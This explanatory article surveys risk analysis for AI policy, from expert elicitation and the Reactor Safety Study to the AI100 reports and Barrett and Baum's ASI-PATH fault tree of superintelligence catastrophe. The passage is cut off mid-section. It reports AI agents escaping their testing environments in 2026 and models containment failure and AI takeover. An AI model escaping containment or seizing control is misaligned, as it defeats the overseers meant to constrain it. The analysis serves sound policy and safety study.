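# Expert risk analysis in AI policy making

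## What risk analysis is and how governments use expert advice

Risk analysis is the systematic study of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Governments use it, and consult experts who can do it, when they must make decisions about a technology whose worst effects have never occurred, such as advanced AI. Some researchers and officials fear that someone could engineer an epidemic with a model's help, or that there could be a *loss of control*, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Governments have no past cases of either to count, so they can ask people who know the field.

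Most of the worry is about *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of it is about *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every respect.

In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments, and policy makers came under pressure to respond. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) explains why the usual methods of risk analysis help them less than one would hope. Those methods require estimates of how likely and how severe a harm would be. For AI, the historical evidence is thin, the models change quickly, and controlled tests do not always predict how a model will behave in use. People may know that a model can help with certain cyberattacks and still be unable to estimate how many more attacks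 an economy will suffer. Policy makers then face what the paper calls an evidence dilemma, in which they can act on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence that may come too late.

### The three questions

The standard definition of risk comes from nuclear engineering. Two American consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An analyst who answers them ends up with a table in which each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole table:

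R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

People often shorten this to "probability times consequence". Kaplan and Garrick thought that was misleading, because multiplication equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both equal one expected death, but few governments would treat them alike. They preferred to sort the scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst. This produces a curve that shows the chance of damage at or above any given level.

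No list of scenarios is ever complete, and the dangerous ones may be those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this objection but argued that it isn't a reason to reject a technology, since any alternative has unimagined scenarios too. They proposed adding a row called "other" and estimating its probability. Part of the evidence for that estimate is that nothing in the row has happened yet. The strength of this evidence depends on how long people have been watching the technology and how stable it is. Decades of similar reactors running without a surprise are much stronger evidence than a few months with an AI model that its maker is about to replace.

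All this assumes that one can put a probability on an event that has never happened. Kaplan and Garrick define probability as a degree of belief and calibrate it with a lottery. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have of drawing 632 or lower, and you can use the same scale for a one-off event. On this view, a shortage of data is the reason to use probabilities. Régis and colleagues instead speak of risk where one can estimate likelihood and severity reliably, and of uncertainty where one cannot. A government that takes the first view can always ask experts for a number, while one that takes the second must sometimes prepare without a reliable number, for instance by making hospitals and power grids harder to disrupt whatever the cause.

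### Assessment and management

Even with a perfect table, governments would still have to decide what to do. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) is the classic statement of this point. A committee of 14 scientists, lawyers and policy specialists wrote it at Congress's request, after regulators had been through bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde and critics had blamed the way agencies estimated the dangers. The committee separated *risk assessment*, which means using the facts to work out what the risk is, from *risk management*, which means deciding what to do about it and also considering costs, engineering and politics.

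The committee divided the assessment of chemicals into four steps. The assessor asks whether the substance causes the illness, how the probability of illness rises with the dose, and how much of the substance people are exposed to. The assessor then combines the answers into a description of the risk and its uncertainty.

Risk assessment is harder to separate from policy decisions when the data are incomplete. For example, experimenters may know what a chemical does at high doses, while the public is exposed to low ones. Someone has to choose a mathematical model to estimate the effects at low doses. The data don't determine which one is right, and a more cautious choice gives a higher estimate of risk. The choice is therefore partly a policy decision, even though it is made during the assessment. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and attributed some of the public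 controversy to people confusing them with the later decision about what to regulate.

The National Research Council committee advised against a proposal to move the assessors into a separate organisation. The assessors lacked knowledge, which moving them would not provide, and a separate body would respond more slowly to what regulators needed to know. The committee instead wanted to achieve the separation through written assessments that give the reason for each doubtful inference, outside scientific review, and common guidelines for all agencies. It conceded that its comparison of agencies showed no clear advantage for any one structure, so its advice on organisation rests more on judgement than on evidence.

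### Asking experts

When data are scarce, risk analysts have to rely on people's judgment for probabilities. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting estimates from experts, including how uncertain they are. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), the engineer M. Granger Morgan recommends it only when the best available research still leaves too little knowledge for a timely decision. He warns policy makers not to mistake it for a cheap substitute for research.

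A careful elicitation takes time. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires a well-defined question, suitable experts, a decision on how they will express their answers, a review of the evidence, an interview that counters known biases, and a record of the experts' reasons. The interview itself is the odd part. In a talk that drew on his paper, Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, showed how it runs with a colleague who often drives to the airport:

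1. Morgan asks for the longest the drive could take in normal traffic. The colleague says 45 minutes.
2. Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer. It once took 60, the colleague remembers, and raises the maximum to 65.
3. Morgan asks for the shortest time, then for the probability of various times in between.
4. Only at the end does he ask for a best estimate.

The order guards against *anchoring*, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting figure. The prodding in the second step guards against overconfidence, the best-documented fault of expert judgement. In 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions, experts gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98 per cent of the time, but it fell outside them more than 2 per cent of the time. Physicists have been overconfident about physical constants too. For over two decades, the error ranges on the recommended speed of light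 excluded the value that physicists now accept.

Asking experts for words instead of numbers does not help. When members of a committee of science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on the word "likely", the lowest probability they attached to it varied from member to member by a factor of about 10,000.

Morgan chooses experts for an elicitation from his own reading of the literature, aiming to include every major school of thought rather than to sample opinion as a poll would. This gives the analyst a lot of influence over the result. His more basic caution is that some subjects have plenty of knowledgeable people but no one who can predict. The more a question depends on how individuals and societies will behave, rather than on physical facts, the more one should doubt that predictive expertise exists. Many questions about AI depend heavily on such behaviour.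 An engineer may know exactly how a model works but have no special ability to predict what criminals will do with it or whether rival companies will slow down.

Specialists disagree about whether to combine experts' answers. Morgan generally prefers to show the spread, because an average of experts who hold different theories may represent nobody's opinion. Others combine the answers, giving more weight to experts who do better on questions with known answers. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* compares this weighting with a plain average across 62 studies and concludes that weighting gives better results. The method requires test questions close enough to the real one, which are hard to write for an unprecedented event.

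The *Delphi method* deals with disagreement by letting experts respond to one another without meeting. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, invented it in the 1950s for a military problem, according to OTexts' *The Delphi method*. A facilitator sends questions to a panel of experts, who return estimates with their reasons. The facilitator then circulates a summary without names, so that nobody defers to a famous colleague. The experts may revise their estimates, and the process repeats. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that answers usually converged, mostly between the first and second rounds, and that where he could check accuracy, it rose with repetition. When nobody can look up the answer, the estimates alone don't show whether a panel converged because its members learned something or because they conformed.

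### Three precedents

The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* estimated the risk of nuclear reactor accidents that had not yet happened. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it had been embarrassed by a 1957 study that estimated 3,400 deaths in a worst-case accident but gave no credible probability for one. In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the commission's leaders expected him to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. Rasmussen's team used diagrams called fault trees to break accidents into chains of component failures, then estimated the probability of each link. Their draft put the probability of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per year of a reactor's operation, and found that much of the danger came from small leaks and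 human error rather than the giant pipe break that regulators had planned for. The executive summary nevertheless compared these uncertain estimates with well-measured risks such as deaths in air crashes. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), outside reviewers in 1978 praised the method but judged that the team had understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant that its operators misread. The study had identified likely paths to disaster well even though its overall estimates were weak, which is a reason to read such a study for its scenarios before its totals.

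The Office of Technology Assessment had a different weakness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), Congress created it in 1972 to provide early indications of the good and bad effects of new technology. Twelve lawmakers from both parties governed it. Its staff took on only what congressional committees requested, and released finished reports to Congress and the public at the same time. They wrote about 750 reports in 23 years, on a budget that the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment to Keep up with Science* puts at about 0.002% of federal spending. In 1995 a new Republican majority looking for savings cut its funding, arguing that the Congressional Research Service could do much of the work. According to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*, the office's neutrality was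 partly to blame, because its staff supplied information and pushed no policies, and its defenders therefore struggled to say what would be lost.

Governments commit themselves more closely to the analysis of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988. Volunteer scientists spend years assessing published research. Government delegates then approve the summary for policy makers line by line, by consensus, with authors in the room. A government cannot easily disown a sentence its own delegates accepted, but a delegation can withhold approval until a sentence it dislikes is softened. The panel also defines terms such as "likely", which means a probability of at least 66 per cent. This addresses Morgan's complaint about vague language.

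### The forms that reach AI policy

AI experts have given policy makers risk analysis in several forms. The simplest is a single probability, such as a *P(doom)*, the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Such a number is easy to quote but hard to check. A *scientific assessment*, like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is a report in which appointed experts summarise what research shows, usually without recommending policy.

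Dangerous AI behavior can also be tested on a small scale, which Rasmussen could not do with a meltdown. A *model evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, often before its release. Evaluators give a model fixed sets of questions, ask specialists to grade its answers, or have people try to coax harmful output from it (red teaming). Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that such tests rarely measure how much more harm a person could do with the model than with a search engine. Even an exact test score can therefore leave officials unsure how much danger the model poses. The researchers propose dividing people's performance on a task with the model by their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means the model gave no help, and 5 means people did five times as well with it. They found few studies of this kind, many with too few participants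 or no comparison group.

The newest form is the *qualified alert* under the European Union's AI law. A panel of independent scientists can send one to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, to warn that a model may pose a systemic risk or a concrete, identifiable one. An alert contains far less information than an assessment, but the AI Office has to decide whether to act on it.

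## Early proposals: the 2009 panel of AI researchers and the call for experts on AI's impact

In 2008 and 2009, a group of AI researchers examined the long-term dangers of their field at the request of a colleague rather than a government. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading AI scientific society. He convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel concluded that a catastrophe was unlikely and that researchers should tell the public so.

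Others outside mainstream AI research, including a software entrepreneur, a judge, a law professor and a small non-profit, also wanted experts to analyse the danger. Most of them were more worried than the panel, and some wanted the experts to have powers such as stopping a project.

### What the panel did and found

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. Many were prominent computer scientists, such as Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They split into subgroups on long-term outcomes, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law, and held discussions by email and phone for several months. They met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

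Molecular biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, soon after a moratorium on such experiments. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that they wanted to produce something as crisp and digestible as the biologists' report, for both scientists and the public. They said they chose Asilomar mainly because it is a fabulous place for a meeting. They saw no other similarity, because the biologists had needed to deal urgently with a sudden new power, whereas AI had progressed gradually, at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

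The subgroup on long-term outcomes reviewed earlier writing about an *intelligence explosion*, in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel was sceptical that this would happen, and equally sceptical of a "coming singularity" (a sudden transformation of the world by technology) and of any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that these outcomes were unlikely and directing their attention to more immediate problems that someone could act on. Even so, the panellists agreed on the value of research into understanding and verifying the full range of a complex system's behaviour, so that fewer systems would behave in ways their makers did not expect. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

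The panel worried more about criminals and hostile governments. The subgroup on shorter-term problems imagined malicious software that would study a person or an organisation for a long time and then secretly do something damaging. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but they recommended work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". The same subgroup wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly.

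The third subgroup asked who should pay when an autonomous system causes unforeseen costs, and whether existing law was adequate for machines that choose medical treatments or weapons targets. It also discussed machines that appear to care about their users without feeling anything, and recommended involving psychologists, ethicists and legal scholars.

The press covered the panel before the interim report came out in August. On 25 July the *New York Times* ran an article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", though most of the scientists had concluded nearly the opposite.

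### The missing argument

Horvitz and Selman wanted researchers to explain to the public why they were comfortable, but their interim report records the panel's scepticism without explaining it. The two chairs mentioned a forthcoming final report, but none seems to have appeared, and Horvitz (2014) did not mention one when he looked back on the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

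The panel answered only the first of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, what might happen. It called the radical outcomes unlikely without giving a probability or a date, and it did not estimate the damage. "Low likelihood" is as vague as the wording Morgan complained about. The vagueness matters because a government might spend a great deal to reduce a one-in-ten risk to most of humanity but reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million risk.

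The call for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" raises a further problem, because Horvitz and Selman expected technical work on the concept to improve understanding of how likely such an event was. If that work had not yet been done, it is hard to see how the panel could already know that the event was improbable. Vague and dramatic claims seem to deserve scepticism until someone states them clearly, but this only justifies declining to believe them. The panel would need a positive reason for comfort to tell the public that scientists are comfortable.

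The nearest thing to a reason in the interim report is the field's slow progress. Slow progress is some evidence that dangerous machines were far off, but almost none about whether people could control them once they existed.

The panel also applied different standards to different dangers. It recommended preparing for AI-assisted crime before anyone had seen any, because such crime was easy to imagine. People had also imagined loss of control for decades, but the panel treated its long history in fiction as a reason for doubt. The difference can be defended on the grounds that criminals already used malicious software and needed only better tools, while loss of control required machines nobody knew how to build. The panel may have reasoned this way, but the argument doesn't appear in the interim report.

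About five years later, Selman recalled in the slide deck *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers now felt differently, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had built methods for reasoning and planning on the assumption that something else would supply the machine with a description of its surroundings, but nothing could do this well. In Selman's view, even Stanley, the self-driving car that Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind". Once neural networks could recognise objects and speech, engineers could connect them to decades of existing methods. The core ideas behind these networks dated from the mid-1980s, but computing power and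 data had been several orders of magnitude too small. Selman added that the field had not predicted this advance, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks.

This raises doubts about the panel's judgment, because its members were chosen for their contributions to AI, yet researchers in the field they led did not foresee how it would develop over the next five years. Selman was giving his impression of his colleagues' views, without survey figures like those later researchers collected, and a change in attitude does not prove that the earlier attitude was mistaken. But if the panel's comfort depended on slow progress, it should have ended when progress sped up.

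Researchers still did not agree on what to do. Selman again compared AI with recombinant DNA research and noted another difference, that biologists could physically contain dangerous experiments and ban a few of them. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but the technologies in them, such as face recognition, already existed or had peaceful uses in cars and financial trading. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems themselves. Engineers might prove mathematically that a system would stay within set limits, or have a separate AI module monitor it as it ran. Selman acknowledged that the mathematical approach has problems when a system meets an environment its designers did not describe in advance.

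### Boards, bans and funding panels

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had reached a far gloomier conclusion in his 2000 *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He cited an estimate by the philosopher John Leslie that the risk of human extinction was at least 30 per cent. Joy wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous research, with international checks that everyone had done so. Scientists and engineers would follow something like a doctor's Hippocratic oath and refuse to build what they judged too dangerous, but he said much less about how they should make that judgment.

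In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, an American federal appeals judge, suggested that Congress create a federal board to make that decision. The board would review research projects in dangerous areas and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Its members would work for the US government and judge projects one at a time.

Posner also had an answer to people who think cost-benefit analysis is useless when nobody knows the probability of a disaster. He proposed running the calculation backwards. Suppose a government spends $10 million a year to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and suppose the money would remove the danger entirely. The spending is worthwhile only if the probability of the disaster is at least

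$10 million ÷ $1 trillion = 1 in 100,000 per year.

Experts then need only say whether the probability is probably above or below one in 100,000, not give an exact figure. If it is well above, the government is spending too little. This makes the experts' task easier, but they could still disagree about whether the probability of an event like the loss of control of AI is above that threshold, and someone would have to put a monetary value on the catastrophe.

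In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis rejected both giving up AI research and regulating it broadly. A government cannot easily verify that its rivals have stopped writing software, so a country that gave up AI research might give a military advantage to one that had not. McGinnis wanted the US government to fund AI designed to be safe. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose the projects, much as panels of scientists choose which medical research to fund, but they would have no power to forbid anything.

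Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy discussed these proposals in their survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can. The survey includes a proposal by Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox for AI research review boards, similar to the university boards that review research on human subjects before it starts. A board would identify research that might lead to AGI and restrict it, with measures ranging from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban. It would also encourage safety research.

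A board that can forbid research has to recognise which research is dangerous. Neural networks would have been hard to judge in 2009, when many specialists had given up on them, and a review board of such specialists would probably have approved a neural network project without much thought. University boards would also have missed much of the later work, which companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu pursued on a scale that Selman said was new to the field. McGinnis's funding panels could also have misjudged which research mattered, but they would have done less harm, because funding the wrong project wastes some money, whereas banning the wrong one stops useful work and may leave the dangerous work alone.

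### Who counts as an expert

Posner and McGinnis assumed that governments could find suitable experts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013) doubted it. MIRI, a Californian non-profit that had recently changed its name from the Singularity Institute, worked on making smarter-than-human AI safe. In a post of 1 May 2013, its director, Luke Muehlhauser, argued that the world needed to train "AGI impact experts" to forecast how AI would develop and how AGI would affect society, and to work out which measures gave humanity the best chance of creating AGI safely. He distinguished them from "Friendly AI experts", who would do the mathematics needed to build trustworthy systems.

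He used the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson's definition of an expert as someone who performs reliably better than others on tasks that represent the field. Chess players meet this standard because their ratings correlate with their ability to find the best move in a position. Respect from peers is a weaker sign of expertise. According to Ericsson, people whose colleagues regard them as experts sometimes do no better than novices at picking stocks, treating psychotherapy patients or making forecasts.

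MIRI objected to the AAAI panel for this reason. Most AI researchers did not know even the basic arguments about AGI's impact, which Muehlhauser found unsurprising because studying them was not their job. He saw little value in the panel's projections, since none of its members was known for studying the subject. Only Alan Mackworth had any connection with research on machine ethics, and it was slight.

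The objection has merit. Morgan advises including every major school of thought in expert elicitation, and the AAAI panel seems to have discussed the intelligence explosion without anyone who had studied it. But Muehlhauser also applied the argument to his own side, conceding that people who know all the arguments about AGI may be no better at predicting anything and that perhaps nobody should place any value on their opinions.

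His solution was training, and he borrowed most of the methods from research on forecasting. Forecasters should state probabilities as numbers, so that others can score them. They should attach signposts to each scenario, meaning observable events that would show whether the world was moving towards it. They should compare their estimates with the average of a group, which often beats most of its members. They should also break large questions into smaller ones, because they may learn some of the answers soon enough to correct themselves.

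The Singularity Institute had already tried the last of these methods. *The Uncertain Future* (2009), a model on a public website, took visitors' own estimates on separate questions, such as how quickly computing power would grow, and calculated what they jointly implied about when advanced AI would arrive. The result informed the visitor's own opinion rather than an agency's decision. Visitors could use the model to find inconsistencies in their beliefs, but not to check whether their original estimates were sound. The same limit applies to the later model by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, which broke an AI catastrophe into a larger set of steps.

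Training of this kind depends on feedback, which a chess player gets within hours but someone who predicts the effects of AGI may not get for decades. Muehlhauser acknowledged this, and he cited research that found both experts and laypeople to be particularly bad at predicting AI. So by his own definition, nobody could yet show that they were an AGI impact expert. A person might build a good record on questions about the next year or two, but nobody knew how well that skill would carry over to long-term predictions.

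A government would also have had to consider the source of the advice. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI existed entirely to host such experts and enable their research, and that it was short of money. He named two British university centres with a similar focus, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. No public body would commission the analysis or be obliged to respond to it. An organisation that raises money to study a danger may be right about it, and AI researchers may be right that their own field is safe, but outsiders have reason to ask both for their arguments.

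Following work by Stuart Armstrong and Sotala, Muehlhauser drew a useful distinction between technologies that need "grind", meaning a lot of money and hard work, and those that need "insight", meaning unexpected new ideas. Progress by grind is easier to predict. He thought AI looked like a matter of insight, and so would be hard to forecast. Selman's account suggests that the panel's critics had misread the field too, since the breakthrough of the following years owed a great deal to grind. The main ideas were already decades old, and the change came from more computing power and data.

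### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz concluded from the AAAI panel that a single study was too short. He wanted a programme that would return to the subject repeatedly, and he thought a university would be its most stable host. He took the idea to Stanford early in 2014, and the university accepted it that June. The result was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100.

A standing committee with changing membership oversees the study. Every five years it recruits a panel, which works for about a year and publishes a report. The committee can also call for special studies in between. Several people from the 2009 panel have helped run the study, and Sheila McIlraith, who was at Asilomar, now chairs the committee, according to AI100.

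In his 2014 framing memo, Horvitz treated loss of control as an open question, asking whether such outcomes were possible, what paths might lead to them, and what research would help people understand or prevent them. This was a change from the interim report, which had recommended telling people that the outcomes were unlikely. He still seemed to expect a reassuring answer. He wrote that anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted", and that studies might calm them by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible. He also asked whether premature anxiety might slow or stop valuable research. He expected that missed opportunities, such as hospitals failing to adopt AI that could save lives, would continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised.

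The first panel, chaired by Peter Stone, another of the 25 participants in the AAAI study, reported in 2016. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* dealt mostly with the effects of AI on a typical North American city, in areas such as transport, health care and policing. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. Unlike the AAAI panel, it gave a reason. Nobody had developed machines that could sustain long-term goals and intentions of their own, and the panel thought nobody was likely to do so in the near future.

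That is better risk analysis, although it reaches a similar conclusion. "Not imminent" is a narrower claim than "unlikely" and leaves the more distant future open. The reason also serves as one of Muehlhauser's signposts, because a reader could later check whether it still held. The panel advised governments to acquire technical expertise in AI at all levels. Officials could hardly make that check without it.

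The second report came in September 2021. According to UT Austin's *As AI Becomes Ubiquitous, There are Risks, Says New AI100 Report* (2021), the panel thought AI had reached a critical turning point. The dangers it considered most pressing were already present or close at hand, including disinformation, discrimination, and a readiness to treat AI as the cure for every social problem. ChatGPT appeared the following year. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist who discussed the third report on its release, said in the hpd interview *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* that the 2021 report had been very positive about the potential for rapid progress but had missed the rise of chatbots.

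Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the third panel, which published *AI Goes Mainstream* on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve main points. One is that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", while older ethical concerns need more attention than ever. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman had complained that science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked practical problems, but the 2026 panel treated some of those outcomes as practical problems.

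The 2009 panel's more specific warnings have held up better than its overall judgement, as happened with the *Reactor Safety Study*. The third report describes cybersecurity as a major area of risk, both from the abuse of AI and from powerful AI systems that might themselves cause harm. The AAAI panel wanted to prepare for this danger before there was evidence of it. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, adds that AI systems have already found serious security flaws in code. The third report also describes military AI as a transformative force in active conflicts, whereas the AAAI panel had wondered about machines that might one day select targets.

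Still, "now emerging" is hardly more precise than "low likelihood". Policy makers can learn from it which way the experts' view has moved, but not how probable a catastrophe is or how much they should be willing to give up to avoid one.

The third panel acknowledged, in discussing its predecessors' forecasts, that even five years earlier few people had predicted where AI would be in 2026. In a seminar on the report, which Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) describes, Wooldridge asked why the field's insiders had underestimated *scaling* the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Scaling means building systems with ever more computing power and data. Selman had noticed the same kind of mistake a decade earlier. On Muehlhauser's account, it should also have been the easier kind to avoid, because scaling is mostly grind.

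The panel now expects scaling to run into limits because new high-quality data is becoming scarce and computing power for the largest models costs too much. It thinks the next advances will come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. This may be correct, but a government that plans around it should remember that earlier panels of eminent researchers also thought they knew roughly how fast the field would move.

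A report every five years is slow for a subject that changes this quickly. The third panel warned, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." The next regular report is due in 2031, though the standing committee can call a special study before then.

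## Risk models of AI catastrophe, from 2017 to 2026

The panels of eminent researchers called an AI catastrophe unlikely, or not imminent, and mostly did not explain how they had reached that view. A risk model requires the analyst to list the events that would lead to the catastrophe and say how they combine, so a critic can dispute one event without disputing the whole conclusion.

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, built ASI-PATH, an early model of this kind for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The model contained no numbers. Later researchers have supplied numbers, mostly for a nearer danger, the use of AI in cyberattacks.

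### How the fault tree works

A *fault tree*, the kind of diagram that Rasmussen's team used for reactor accidents, shows which combinations of events and conditions would produce a given failure. The analyst puts the failure, known as the *top event*, at the top and works downwards, asking at each level what would have to happen first. Logic gates join the levels. An AND gate means that everything directly below it must happen, while an OR gate means that one thing is enough. A hospital loses power, for example, if the mains supply AND the backup generator fail, and the generator fails if it has no fuel OR someone has left it switched off.

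Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, chose as their top event a global catastrophe that a superintelligence brings about. They follow one story of how this might happen. People build a *seed AI*, which can improve its own software or hardware. It creates a more intelligent successor, the successor does the same, and this *takeoff* ends in a superintelligence with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. The superintelligence then uses that power disastrously. For the story to come true, six conditions must all hold:

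1. A takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the catastrophe in this scenario does not happen. The list helps people identify what they disagree about. The AAAI panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion concerned the first condition. Writers who expect very intelligent minds to become cooperative of their own accord dispute the fifth.

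Three of the conditions have smaller trees beneath them: the creation of a seed AI, the failure of containment and the failure of human attempts at safe goals. The seed AI has an OR gate because people might create one by writing a program with human-level general intelligence, by writing one that is good only at AI research, or by copying a human brain into a computer. The brain-copying branch has an AND gate because engineers would have to scan the brain, turn the scan into a digital model and run the model. Many branches also have an "other" box, on the same principle as Kaplan and Garrick's extra row.

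The choice of gate in a fault tree can affect the result more than any of the probabilities. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that engineers might build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI changes itself, openness to later training, and anything else. They did not know whether one measure would be enough or all were necessary, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose that each measure has a 50 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, the attempt to make the AI safe fails only when all four do, with a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If all four are necessary, it fails when any of them does, with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. Two experts who agreed on all four probabilities could therefore differ by a factor of 15 on the probability of failure.

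Their account of containment has a similar ambiguity, which they seem not to have noticed. They write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence, but then restate this as a takeoff *and* a failure to contain the result. Their scenario requires both, because a superintelligence that stays confined has not gained any advantage.

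### Putting numbers on the tree

In ASI-PATH every box is simply true or false. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because many of them were highly uncertain, and rigorous estimates would have taken far more research than one paper allowed. They wanted others to add numbers later, and the arithmetic is easy. Since all six conditions must hold, the probability of the catastrophe is the product of their probabilities. The figures in this example are invented:

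| Condition | Probability, if the conditions above it hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is possible | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| People create a seed AI | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Containment fails | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | 0.4 | 0.112 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.9 | 0.101 |
| Nothing deters the AI | 0.9 | 0.091 |

The result is about 9 per cent. If better containment halved the third figure to 0.25, the result would fall to about 4.5 per cent.

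Experts must estimate each probability on the assumption that the conditions above it hold, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an expert thinks that AI developers in general have a 0.4 probability of failing to make an AI's goals safe. The calculation applies this figure only to cases where containment has already failed, perhaps because the developers were in a hurry. Developers who were careless about containment were probably careless about goals too, so the right figure might be 0.8, which would double the total to 18 per cent. An analyst who asks six people six separate questions and multiplies their answers will miss this connection.

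Omissions can distort the total in either direction. If the tree lacks a condition that is also necessary, the total is too high, because multiplying by another probability below 1 would have reduced it. If the tree lacks a whole pathway, the total is too low. ASI-PATH does not cover terrorists who use AI to make a virus, or an AI that seizes control without first redesigning itself. Suppose such a pathway has a probability of 5 per cent and is independent of the one in the table. The probability that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is then

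1 − (1 − 0.091) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 14 per cent.

The 9 per cent is therefore only a minimum for AI catastrophe as a whole, though people could easily quote it as the total.

### Adding decisions

A fault tree shows how things can go wrong but not what people might do about it. Barrett and Baum therefore combined it with *influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from a decision to each event whose probability it would change. They included five interventions: boards that review risky research, encouragement of safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. The review boards have a separate arrow to each way of creating a seed AI, because a board might be good at stopping a large project that imitates the brain but poor at stopping an AI that emerges from existing networks. Once the tree has numbers, an analyst can compare the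 total probability of catastrophe with and without an intervention.

A decision may also lower one probability while raising another. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) discusses confinement as an example. Cutting an AI off from the outside world makes it less likely to escape, but it also gives the AI less opportunity to learn what people value, which makes unsafe goals more likely. In the invented example, halving the probability that containment fails would leave the overall risk unchanged if the same measure doubled the probability of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.8. An analyst who modeled only the effect on containment would recommend strict confinement even though it did not reduce the risk.

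### Experts who disagree

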